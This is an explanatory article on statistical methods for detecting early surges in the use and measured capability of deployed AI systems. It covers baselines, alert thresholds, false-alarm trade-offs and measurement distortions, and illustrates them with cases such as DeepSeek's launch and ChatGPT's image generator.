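# Early detection of surges in the use and capability of deployed AI systems

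## What counts as an early warning of a surge

Early detection of surges in artificial intelligence (AI) means noticing, within days to months, that people have begun to use a deployed system much more, or that its measured ability has begun to improve much faster. A system is deployed once people outside the developer can use it, either through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Most of the detection methods predate these systems. Quality engineers in the 1920s used them to distinguish a machine going out of adjustment from ordinary variation between parts, and health departments later adopted them to spot outbreaks in daily patient counts.

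Here, a surge is a rise in use or measured capability well beyond what the earlier level and trend predict. The trend matters because AI use grows quickly even when nothing unusual is happening. In October 2026, Google's model APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (fragments of text, often short words) a minute, up 40% in a quarter, according to the company's earnings figures in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). The same figures show that volume had more than quadrupled in a year. Four quarters of 40% growth would multiply it by 3.8, so the latest quarter roughly continued the existing trend.

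The companies that operate these systems need the warning first, because they have to find the computing capacity. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* reports that after OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 in July 2026, traffic on its programming tool Codex and its office agent ChatGPT Work reached about twice the previous peak within 48 hours. OpenAI's engineers changed how they ran the model to give each subscriber about 10% more capacity. Operators also watch for jumps in abusive requests, such as those from stolen accounts or automated fraud. Developers care more about capability, because several have promised stronger safeguards once a model passes a stated level of ability, and they can keep that promise only if they notice when a model reaches it. Governments want warnings about both use and capability for oversight, but they usually have much less data.

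### Use and capability

Deployed AI systems automatically log each request with a timestamp, so an operator can measure use by counting requests, tokens or active accounts by the hour. To measure capability, someone has to run a test. The result may be a score or a time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. New results tend to arrive when a developer releases a new model, perhaps a few times a year.

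Having few test results limits how early a warning about capability can come. Suppose the time horizon of a developer's best model doubles every six months, and quarterly tests give 60, 85 and 120 minutes. If the doubling time then drops to three months, the next result is 240 minutes, where the old trend predicted 170. One high result could equally come from an unusually good model or a lucky test run, and checking it takes another quarter. During that quarter, an operator counting requests would collect about ninety more daily figures. Capability indexes, which combine results from many tests into one score per model, make each data point more reliable but don't provide more of them.

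Use and capability can change independently. A price cut raises the use of an unchanged model, and a model may gain an ability that few of its users try.

### New events and running totals

The quantity to watch for surges in use is incidence, the number of new events in a period, such as requests per day. Companies often prefer to announce running totals, which are larger and never fall, but these are poor for detecting surges. Suppose a service has handled 100,000 requests a day for a year, 36.5 million in all. If daily requests suddenly double, incidence rises 100% on the first day. A week later, the running total is 37.9 million instead of the expected 37.2 million, a difference of less than 2%. If the surge ends, incidence drops but the running total keeps rising.

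Running totals also make analysts overconfident. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated 500 epidemics at each of three levels of measurement noise and fitted the same simple model twice, once to new cases and once to accumulated cases. With accumulated cases, the model's 99% confidence interval contained the true transmission rate only about 25% of the time. Each total contains all the errors in the earlier ones, so the curve looks smooth and the model fits it closely, but the close fit is little evidence that the estimate is right.

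### Three shapes of change

Epidemiologists distinguish several kinds of departure from a baseline, which is the set of values they expect if nothing has changed. *Innovation in observation* lists trends, spikes and step shifts. The same patterns occur in the use of AI systems. The table shows a hypothetical service with a baseline of 100,000 requests a day, where something changes on day 4. It leaves out random variation.

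| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief spike | 100 | 100 | 100 | 130 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lasting shift in level | 100 | 100 | 100 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Faster growth (3% a day) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 113 | 116 | 119 | 123 |

A news story might cause the spike, and a large new customer might cause the shift. Growth might speed up because each group of new users brings in the next. This faster growth has the largest consequences of the three changes. The third series overtakes the second on day 12 and reaches 243 thousand requests a day after thirty days of growth. It also takes the longest to detect. If ordinary days vary by about 10 thousand requests in either direction, an extra 3 thousand on the first day is invisible, while an extra 30 thousand stands out at once.

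Real figures can be gentler still. Token use on OpenAI's API rose from six billion a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Spread evenly, that is growth of about 3.7% a week, or half a percent a day, which the difference between a Tuesday and a Sunday could easily hide. (The two figures can't settle whether the growth was in fact even.)

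Detection is also slow because many detectors compare today's count with the average of recent days, which rises along with the growth. On day 10 the third series is 23% above its old level but only 12% above the mean of the previous seven days. It stays about 12% above that moving mean for as long as the growth continues, so waiting longer does not make the signal clearer.

Simulations confirm that gradual change is hard to detect, though brief spikes can be hard too. In *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022), models that assume an abrupt change either misjudged the timing of a gradual one or, if it was slow enough, failed to detect it properly. *Simulation Based Evaluation of Time Series for Syndromic Surveillance of Cattle* tested two detectors on artificial outbreaks of different shapes. Both did best on rises that held at a constant level and less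 well on linear ones. Exponential rises and single-day spikes were among the hardest to detect. A detector can miss a spike entirely if random variation lowers that day's count, whereas it detects steady growth late but has repeated chances to do so.

### From the event to the decision

It takes time to detect an event, issue a warning and act on it. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, sets out a timeline for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that runs from a person's exposure to a disease, through symptoms, data capture and an automated alert, to an investigation and then an intervention. For AI systems, four points are enough: the event, its appearance in the data, the alert, and the decision about what to do.

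In a hypothetical case, requests to a service begin to surge on 1 June, and each day's count reaches the analysts two days later. The detector raises an alert on 8 June, when the count for 6 June arrives. Managers rule out a counting error and rent more servers on 11 June. The reporting delay, from an event to its appearance in the data, is two days. The detection delay, from the start of the surge to the alert, is seven days. No detector could have raised the alert before 3 June, when the count for 1 June arrived, without faster data or a nowcast, which is an estimate of recent counts that allows for reports still to come.

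Outsiders face much longer reporting delays because they see data only when a company chooses to publish it. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) collects OpenAI's announcements of how many people use ChatGPT each week: over 900 million in February 2026, over a billion at the end of August, and 1.2 billion in September or October. These figures can't confirm the sharp autumn acceleration they appear to show. Much of the growth may have happened during the summer, since "over a billion" could mean well over a billion, and the list has no figures between February and the end of August to check this against.

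Public health researchers have measured each step from an event's emergence to the early response. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, reconstructed the dates for 41 health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The median time from an event's emergence to its first record in any system was 6 days, though the slowest took 157. Notifying the responsible authority took a median of 0 days, and completing the early response took another 8. Only 11 of the 41 events met all three targets of seven days for detection, one for notification and seven for response. The countries picked the events themselves, so the medians may not hold for outbreaks in general. In this group, the median response took at least as long as the median detection, and a better statistical test would not have shortened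 the response.

Bochner and colleagues also had to decide when an event begins. For diseases that are always present, they used the date on which cases had risen by a predetermined amount above the baseline. Measuring detection delay for a gradual surge in AI use requires a similar rule, because slow growth has no clear start date.

### False alarms, delays and missed surges

A detector usually computes a statistic each day and raises an alert the first time the statistic passes a threshold. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (Kor, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2025) defines the delay as the time of that first crossing minus the time of the change. A crossing when no surge has begun is a false alarm, and a surge that ends without a crossing is a missed surge.

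The standard measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean time a detector runs before a false alarm when nothing changes. If a test applied once a day has a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, and the days are independent, the average run length is 1/0.01, or 100 days. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, uses tests of this kind to show that the average guarantees little about when a false alarm will occur. The waiting time varies widely around its mean. In this example, the chance of at least one false alarm within 100 days is 63%, and a false alarm is certain if the test runs indefinitely.

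A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a surge. The next table compares two daily tests on the hypothetical service, now with random daily variation around the baseline of 100 (normally distributed, standard deviation 10). For the average day of the alert, day 1 is the first day of the surge.

| | 1% test | 0.1% test |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold (thousand requests) | 123 | 131 |
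| Average run length | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| Chance of a false alarm within a year | 97% | 31% |
| Chance of missing a one-day spike to 130 | 25% | 54% |
| Average day of alert, lasting shift to 130 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Average day of alert, growth of 3% a day | 5.7 | 7.9 |

Better detectors reduce the trade-off between fast detection and few false alarms, but can't remove it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the data shift by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a change too small to see by eye. The example uses CUSUM, a detector that adds up evidence over time. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM signals 60 observations after the change, which would be two months of daily data. With a threshold of 1 it would react faster, but it raises a false alarm at observation 112. The paper also gives a limit that holds for every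 detector when false alarms are rare: the minimum delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm. For a change of a given size, raising the run length from 100 to 1,000 therefore increases the minimum delay by about half.

Some users want a stronger guarantee than one on the average time to a false alarm: a cap on the probability of ever raising one. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, build detectors for both guarantees. In their analysis, the cap adds a detection delay that grows at most with the logarithm of the monitoring time before the change.

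A test that looks reasonable can miss many surges, as an experiment on hospital data shows. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) added 310 kinds of simulated outbreak to real daily counts from emergency departments around Seattle, and set six detectors to raise one alert per 100 days on average. The weakest detected 34% of the outbreaks and the best 54%. Even the best was good mainly at detecting sudden jumps. It raised an alert 84% of the time when a syndrome that averaged 35 visits a day doubled for a single day, but only 55% to 74% of the time when the same number of extra visits was spread over two days. The study reports an alert rate rather than a false-alarm rate because the hospital counts probably already included real outbreaks. Records of AI use have the same problem, because nobody can be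 sure that last year's logs contain no surge.

The right threshold depends on how much work or disruption an alert causes. Buehler and colleagues note that a low threshold ties up staff in investigations, while a high one may delay the response. The choice is harder because real surges are rare. If a service has one real, lasting surge a year, the 1% test also produces between three and four false alarms, so roughly one alert in five is real. With the 0.1% test, nearly three in four are real. The 1% test is good enough for an operator whose engineers can check an alert in an hour by looking at which accounts sent the extra requests, but probably not for a developer that would hold back a product because of an alert.

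## Choosing a measure of use and knowing what distorts it

The size of a surge depends on what the observer counts. In February 2026 Anthropic's chatbot Claude gained many new users during a public dispute between the company and the Pentagon over military uses of AI. According to Fortune (2026), daily sign-ups quadrupled between the start of the year and early March, while free active users rose by a little over 60%. *Anthropic's Claude takes top App Store spot after Trump's federal ban* (Çıtak, 2026) reported that paying subscribers more than doubled and that the app climbed from outside the top 100 in Apple's US store at the end of January to first place on 28 February. Claude was less prominent among software developers, with its Sonnet 4.5 model coming fifth for the month on OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models, according to *Claude dethrones ChatGPT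 as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026).

These figures are compatible. Sign-ups count only new users, so they can quadruple in weeks while the number of active users, most of whom joined earlier, grows more slowly. The OpenRouter ranking covers a different group of users. A monthly figure also understates a rise that comes mostly in the last week.

The table compares eight common measures. The delays it lists apply to outsiders, since an operator can usually see its own logs within minutes or hours.

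| Measure | Who holds it | New figures | Delay for outsiders | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Operator | Continuously | Months, if published at all | The size of each request |
| Tokens | Operator; OpenRouter for its own traffic | Continuously; daily on OpenRouter | About a day on OpenRouter, months elsewhere | How many people or tasks lie behind them |
| Active accounts | Operator | Daily or weekly | Irregular, often months | Heavier use by the same people |
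| Agent sessions | Maker of the agent software | Continuously | Rarely public | How much work each session contains |
| Spending | Operator; payment firms for their customers | Monthly or quarterly | Weeks to months | Free use, and the effect of price changes |
| App downloads | App stores; research firms' estimates | Daily | Days | Repeat use, websites and APIs |
| Web traffic | Website owner; outside estimates | Daily | Days | Apps, APIs and AI built into other sites |
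| Survey shares | Statistical agencies and researchers | Every two weeks to yearly | Weeks to months | How much each user uses |

### Counts from the operator's logs

Requests are the easiest to count, but a one-line question and a request to summarise a long report each count as one. Token counts track the amount of computing more closely. The number of active accounts comes closest to the number of people using a system, although one person can hold several accounts and thousands of employees can share a company's single API account.

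An agent session is one run of a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, often using other software. Sessions are an unreliable measure of tasks because companies don't agree on where one ends. For example, Hermes Agent, the app with the most tokens in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) that September, runs persistently and keeps its memory between sessions, so a single installation can do weeks of work.

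Operators also need separate counts for each channel. On 2 March 2026 Claude's website failed while its API kept working, according to Tech Newsday's *Claude experiences global outage amid surge in app downloads* (2026). Anthropic blamed unprecedented demand, KQ2 reported. A single total for both channels could have looked normal if a fall in chat traffic had cancelled out a rise in API traffic. The counting system can also fail, leaving a gap that can look like a collapse in use followed by a jump. Four days before the website failure, Anthropic's customers had trouble getting usage reports for at least six hours, according to Anthropic's *Outage in usage reporting* (2026).

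### Public series

Outsiders can track token use on OpenRouter almost daily. The company adds up prompt and response tokens for each UTC day and ranks models by their totals over the last one, seven or thirty complete days. It leaves out requests that users keep private. To list fast-rising models, it compares the last seven days with the seven before. It includes only models with at least a million tokens in the more recent week, because a few extra requests can produce a huge percentage increase when a model has had little use. OpenRouter warns that the figures cover only its own traffic, and that models differ in how much they write and in how they divide text into tokens.

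Token traffic and revenue can also change at different rates. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter's traffic reached about 250 trillion tokens a month while its revenue per token fell by about 60%, as developers moved to cheaper models. After a 60% fall, traffic has to grow 2.5-fold to keep revenue level, so an analyst who tracked only revenue would miss most of the growth in use.

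Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic, ranks AI services each day on its Radar site. The ranking is based on requests to its domain name system (DNS) resolver, which looks up the numerical addresses of websites people want to visit. Radar groups these lookups by service (Belson, *No hallucinations here*). A rank doesn't show volume, so a service can double its traffic and keep the same rank, or rise because a rival has shrunk. DNS lookups also can't separate use of a website's AI features from use of the rest of the site. Willison suspects that the ranking undercounts Google's Gemini for this reason, since people also use it on google.com. Even a stable service's rank can change with the day of the week. In early March 2025, ChatGPT ranked in the mid-50s among all internet services on weekdays and near 60th at weekends, according to Cloudflare's *Global expansion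 in Generative AI* (2025).

Surveys cover the whole economy, including companies that publish nothing, but their results depend heavily on who answers them. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The 18% and 78% figures differ largely because of firm size. Firms with 250 or more employees are the heaviest adopters, and they employ 56% of workers although they make up less than 1% of firms.

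The 18% comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has new results every two weeks. That is unusually frequent for an official survey, but it still cannot give a warning within days. About 20,000 firms answered each round in late 2025. With a simple random sample of that size, the difference between two rounds would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The share of firms using AI had been rising by 3.9 points a year, or 0.15 points a round. If that pace doubled, the extra growth would take five rounds, or ten weeks, to reach twice the standard error. The survey's weighting probably makes the wait longer.

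### Changes that imitate a surge

Agents can multiply requests and tokens without adding users. Suppose a service handles 10,000 tasks a day, each as one chat request of 2,000 tokens. Users then hand 500 of those daily tasks to an agent, which makes 40 requests per task, of 2,500 tokens each.

| Per day | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| Requests | 10,000 | 29,500 | 2.95 |
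| Tokens | 20 million | 69 million | 3.45 |

Whether this is a surge depends on why someone is counting. The operator needs about three and a half times the computing capacity, but the same increase would mislead a government that wants to know whether more people have taken up AI. Tracking tokens per request and requests per account alongside the totals shows which has changed.

Part of the growth in OpenAI's API traffic between October 2025 and March 2026 was of this kind. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) links that winter's capacity shortage to agents, which use far more tokens than ordinary chat. In early April, OpenAI switched business customers of Codex from per-message to per-token pricing. Such a change can also make spending figures jump.

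One large customer can change a service's total traffic by itself. If a customer that sends 5% of the requests builds the model into a popular product and its traffic grows sevenfold, the total rises by 30% even if no other customer's traffic changes. Recalculating the total without the largest account would reveal this. Similarly, excluding new customers shows how much they contributed to a rise. Monthly traffic to Cloudflare's generative AI customers rose 251% between February 2024 and February 2025, and 234% without the customers that had joined in the final months, so newcomers explained little of the rise.

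Automated traffic causes larger errors. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood a website with requests to make it fail. On 23 February 2024, an attack on one of Cloudflare's AI customers accounted for more than 20% of requests to all of its AI customers. A count that included the blocked requests would have overstated genuine use by at least a quarter.

Product launches bring real users, though many are only curious. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand nearly reached the limits of its systems within 48 hours, and the company paused new sign-ups. An analyst quoted in *Chinese AI model Kimi K3 halts new signups amid skyrocketing demand* (Hajdari, 2026) said that new models typically cause a spike in interest. Some of a new model's traffic also comes from its predecessors. In September 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash entered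 OpenRouter's ranking with eight trillion tokens, while two versions of the older V4 Flash had nearly 16 trillion between them. Only tracking the combined total for all three from before the launch to after it can separate growth from switching.

### A reworded survey question

Changing a definition can create an apparent surge, as happened in the Census Bureau's survey. Until October 2025 the bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it changed the question to ask about use "in any of its business functions", which includes marketing, administration and finance. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to 17%, and attributes the jump to the wording. At the earlier pace of 3.9 points a year, a seven-point rise would have taken almost two years.

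No single correction factor can join the two series. Allen found that the jump ranged from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing. European data don't supply a factor either. The St. Louis Fed economists applied the relationship between narrow and broad questions in European surveys to the last American figure under the old wording, and predicted that 45% of firms would report using AI for any purpose, but only 17% did. If the bureau had asked half of its sample the old question for a few more rounds, it could have measured the effect of the wording directly.

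Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that a bureau economist who worked on the survey opposed changing the question because it meant starting again. The new question does capture more of what firms do with AI. The share of firms using AI was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and analysts have to build their baseline from those months onwards.

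### Faster growth from a changing mix

The growth rate of a total can rise even when none of its parts is growing faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the overall growth rate moved closer to Anthropic's.

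The effect appears in a simple hypothetical market where firm A's revenue grows 3.5-fold every year, firm B's grows tenfold, and B starts with 10% of the total revenue.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 90 | 315 | 1,103 | 3,859 |
| Firm B | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 100 | 415 | 2,103 | 13,859 |
| Growth of the total over the year | | 4.2-fold | 5.1-fold | 6.6-fold |
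| B's share at year end | 10% | 24% | 48% | 72% |

The total's growth over a year is the average of the two firms' growth, weighted by their shares at the start of that year. In the first year, A has 90% of the total and grows 3.5-fold while B has 10% and grows tenfold, so the total grows by a factor of 0.90 × 3.5 + 0.10 × 10 = 4.15. B starts the second year with 24%, which raises the total's growth to 5.07 even though neither firm has sped up. An analyst can remove this effect by keeping the original weights, which gives 4.15 every year. The same distortion occurs within a single company when a fast-growing product, such as a coding agent, gains share from a slower one.

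The mix of companies explains only part of the acceleration in Todd's figures. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had begun 2026 with equal revenue, annual growth of 3.5-fold and tenfold would average 6.75-fold, short of the eightfold growth in his figures. The rest came from faster growth at Anthropic. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April, according to The Decoder. Todd puts its first-quarter growth at an annualised 81-fold, equivalent to tripling every three months for a year. He doubts that this can last, because there isn't enough computing capacity to support it.

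### Three surges and what the public could see

DeepSeek launched its chatbot on 10 January 2025. Web searches and downloads rose first. DeepSeek's Google Trends score for search interest, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 2 to 100 between 20 and 27 January (Economy Middle East, 2025). On Friday 24 January, Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025) estimated that people had downloaded the app more than a million times. By Monday 27 January, the figure was 2.6 million and the app ranked first in Apple's US store. Reuters (2025) reported that DeepSeek had outages that day and limited new registrations, which it blamed on a cyberattack.

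So the public had a warning three days before the operator acted, but it was weak because the app was two weeks old, with no baseline, and a running total could not show how fast downloads were rising. A weekly comparison came later, when Lee (2025), in *MMM*, estimated that the app's daily users between 22 and 28 January were more than 700% above the previous week. Lee also counted over 23 million downloads in the first 19 days. The total on day 17 was 2.6 million, so either about 20 million people installed the app in two or three days or the two estimates cover different things. Combining figures from different research firms can create an apparent surge as easily as rewording a survey can.

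In Cloudflare's rankings of AI services, DeepSeek rose from ninth on 26 January to third on 29 January. But Cloudflare (2025) made these rankings available daily only from 4 February; before that, it published them once a year. Cloudflare also recorded DDoS attacks on AI websites from 20 to 31 January, with more than a billion attack requests on the 29th. It did not name the targets, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of DeepSeek's trouble came from attackers. Still, much of the demand seems to have been real. On 6 February DeepSeek stopped selling API credit because it was short of servers, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025), and The Japan Times (2025) reported that it resumed only after nearly three weeks.

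OpenAI limited use of ChatGPT's image generator before outside estimates showed much of a surge. It released the feature on Tuesday 25 March 2025, and by Friday it had imposed temporary limits because the load was "melting" its graphics processors (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*). Yet estimates for that week showed downloads of the app up only 11% and weekly users up 5% (Daily Sabah, *ChatGPT usage hits record after rollout of viral feature Ghibli*). This is probably because people who already had the app were making the pictures. In roughly the first week, 130 million users made more than 700 million images (Business Standard, *'India is now our fastest-growing market', says OpenAI COO on ChatGPT boom*).

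New users came in the second week, as OpenAI extended the feature to everyone. On 31 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour (Engadget, *ChatGPT gained one million new users in an hour today*, 2025). Pandey (2025), in *MMM*, estimated that downloads rose 216% that week and weekly users 27%. The app already had more than 200 million weekly users, so a 27% increase meant at least 54 million more people. That is more than twice DeepSeek's downloads in its first 19 days, although DeepSeek's percentage increase, at 700%, was much larger.

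In the third case, from September 2026, OpenAI opened its new model GPT-6 Astra to paying users. On 9 September its head of product called demand unprecedented and warned of a possible pause in subscriptions. The next day the company stopped new sign-ups for its $200-a-month plan, whose subscribers put the most strain on its systems (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). OpenAI had also said that Astra could use up subscribers' allowances faster than the previous model, so some of the extra load probably came from heavier use per person.

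Outsiders had little data to check the company's statements against. Astra was not among the ten most used models in OpenRouter's ranking, which had figures up to 15 September, because use through ChatGPT subscriptions doesn't pass through OpenRouter. Sign-ups for the $200 plan were also no longer a usable measure of demand, because the pause kept them at zero however many people wanted to join.

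## Setting a baseline and a daily alert threshold

An operator that counts requests every day needs to know how high an ordinary day's count can go. The usual procedure is to choose a reference period, model its trend and weekday pattern, remove the effect of past surges, estimate how much ordinary days vary, and set an alert threshold that they rarely exceed.

### The reference period

The baseline comes from a stretch of past data called the reference period. Old data may come from a time when the service had different customers and prices. The latest days may already contain the start of a surge, which would raise the baseline and make the following days look less unusual, so many methods leave a gap between the reference period and the day they test. Among the methods described below, the gap ranges from zero to 26 weeks.

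Some breaks in a data series make the older data useless as a baseline. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* used reference periods of only 8 and 12 weeks because the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted Brazil's longer records. A change in how a company counts requests has the same effect.

### Growth and weekdays

The simplest baseline is the mean of the reference period, but it is too low for a fast-growing service. Suppose a service grows steadily by 0.63% a day, or tenfold a year. The previous 28 days are on average 14.5 days in the past, so today's level is nearly 10% above their mean even without a surge. Suppose also that this mean is 100 thousand requests, the standard deviation is 10 thousand, and the alert limit is 130 thousand, three standard deviations above the mean. If today's expected count were equal to the mean, only 0.135% of ordinary days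 would exceed the limit, giving one false alarm every two years. Because the expected count is actually 109 thousand, about 2% of ordinary days exceed it, giving one every seven weeks. The error is larger if there is a gap between the reference period and today. With a reference period from 56 to 15 days ago, today's level is 25% above the mean.

The remedy is to fit a trend, usually log μ = α + βt, where μ is the expected count on day t and β is the daily growth rate. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means constant percentage growth, and for this service β is 0.0063. In *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019) ran RAMMIE, an English health detector, with and without a trend. Without one, it raised many more false alarms on some rising series.

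Projecting a trend forward adds its own errors. Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*, forecast daily COVID-19 cases in 316 English local authorities, which averaged 216 cases a day. The typical error (root mean square) was 40 cases one day ahead and 103 cases fourteen days ahead.

The day of the week also affects how large a surge must be to trigger an alert. Suppose a service for office workers gets 110 thousand requests on each weekday and 75 thousand on each weekend day. Even with no random variation, any seven consecutive days have a mean of 100 thousand and a standard deviation of 17 thousand, so a limit three standard deviations above the mean is 151 thousand. Traffic would have to rise 37% on a Tuesday to pass that limit, but would have to double on a Sunday. *Correcting for day of the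 week and public holiday effects* (Buckingham-Jeffery, Morbey and colleagues, 2017) reports that uncorrected weekly patterns in family doctors' data can cause both false alarms and late detection.

An analyst can give each day of the week its own multiplying factor, or compare weekdays only with weekdays and weekends with weekends. Public holidays often belong with the weekends. An analyst can also monitor seven-day totals, which always include each day of the week once, but these dilute sudden changes. If requests double for one day, the weekly total rises by only about a seventh.

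### Removing past surges

An old surge in the reference period can raise the alert threshold enough to hide a new one. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) shows this with a 2011 salmonella outbreak in Germany caused by contaminated sprouts. Just after that outbreak, a simple detector's threshold was so high that the detector would have missed a smaller one.

*Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) gives a procedure for separating outbreaks from ordinary counts. The procedure fits a model to the whole series and marks any count more than two standard deviations above its expected value. Because outbreaks often last longer than a week, it also marks neighbouring weeks more than 1.5 standard deviations above their expected values. It then replaces the marked counts with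 random values from the fitted model, refits the model, and repeats these steps until there are no more counts to mark. With an expected count of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the limit is 140, or 130 for neighbouring weeks.

Removing too many high counts produces false alarms. Some high counts are ordinary variation, and without them the data look steadier than they are, so the threshold is set too low. Removing high counts is also unsuitable after a lasting change. If a large customer joins permanently, the analyst should add a step to the baseline or start a new reference period, because the higher counts are now normal.

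### Estimating the spread

If events occur independently at a constant rate, their daily number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With a mean of 100 events a day, the standard deviation is 10, and a limit three standard deviations above the mean is 130. Real events are rarely independent, since one user can send many requests in a row and a news story can bring thousands of people to the same service at once. The result is overdispersion, which is more variation than independent events would produce. If the true variance is 400, the standard deviation is 20 and the limit of 130 is only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. By the normal approximation, about 7% of ordinary days exceed it, or one day in 15.

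The negative binomial distribution allows for this by letting the underlying rate vary randomly from day to day. Its variance is μ + μ²/k. A small k means a lot of extra variation, while a very large k makes the distribution nearly Poisson. In this example, k = 100²/(400 − 100), or about 33. Three standard deviations above the mean is now 160. The distribution also has a longer upper tail than the normal, so the limit has to be about 169 for only 0.135% of days to exceed it.

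The Poisson model doesn't work for a large AI service because it greatly understates daily variation. For a mean of 100,000 requests a day, it gives a standard deviation of 316, or 0.3%, so almost any ordinary day would raise an alert. A realistic standard deviation is 10,000, which corresponds to a k of about 100 in the negative binomial model. The term μ²/k then makes up nearly all of the variance, so the standard deviation stays near 10% of the mean as the service grows.

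Another common model, the quasi-Poisson, sets the variance to φμ, where φ is a constant. In the example with a mean of 100 and a variance of 400, φ is 4. The two models give the same variance at that mean but differ as the mean grows. If the mean rises to 400, the standard deviation is 40 under the quasi-Poisson and 72 under the negative binomial with the same k. Enki, Noufaily and colleagues found in *Taylor's power law and the statistical modelling of infectious disease data* that the variance followed a power of the mean in data on several hundred organisms. The quasi-Poisson corresponds to a power of 1, and the negative binomial approaches a power of 2 at high counts. An operator can check which model fits better by comparing the variance in low-traffic and high-traffic months.

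### Setting the limit

The limit has to allow for errors in the baseline as well as for variation in the new count. For a steady series, Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, give the correct upper limit as

ȳ + t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of n reference days. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in s. The square root allows for the uncertainty in the mean.

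A baseline with a trend and weekday factors needs a similar allowance. The hypothetical service grows tenfold a year, and its reference period runs from 56 to 15 days ago. The fitted level in the middle of that period is 80 thousand requests a day, and 35 days of growth at 0.63% a day bring it to 100 thousand today. The weekday factor is 1.10 for a Tuesday and 0.75 for a Sunday, so the expected counts are 110 and 75 thousand. The standard deviation on ordinary days is 10%, and uncertainty about the trend and the weekday factors raises it to about 12%. A limit of three standard deviations is 36% above the expected count, or 150 thousand on a Tuesday and 102 thousand on a Sunday. A count of 120 thousand would raise an alert on a Sunday but not on a Tuesday.

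### The Farrington algorithm

Many European health agencies use a regression method that Farrington, Andrews and colleagues (1996) introduced in *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease*. They designed it to process weekly infection reports automatically, for diseases with very different patterns and frequencies. The original version works as follows:

1. Take the counts for the same week of the year, and for the three weeks on either side, from each of the past five years. This gives 35 counts from the same season.
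2. Fit a trend of the form log μ = α + βt, with variance φμ and φ at least 1.
3. Keep the trend only if it is statistically significant at the 5% level, the data cover at least three years, and the predicted count does not exceed the highest past count.
4. Give less weight to unusually high past counts and fit the model again.
5. Predict this week's count, μ, and calculate an upper limit, U, after a transformation that makes the counts more symmetrical.
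6. Calculate the exceedance score, (y − μ)/(U − μ), where y is the observed count. Raise an alert if the score is 1 or more and there have been at least five cases in the past four weeks.

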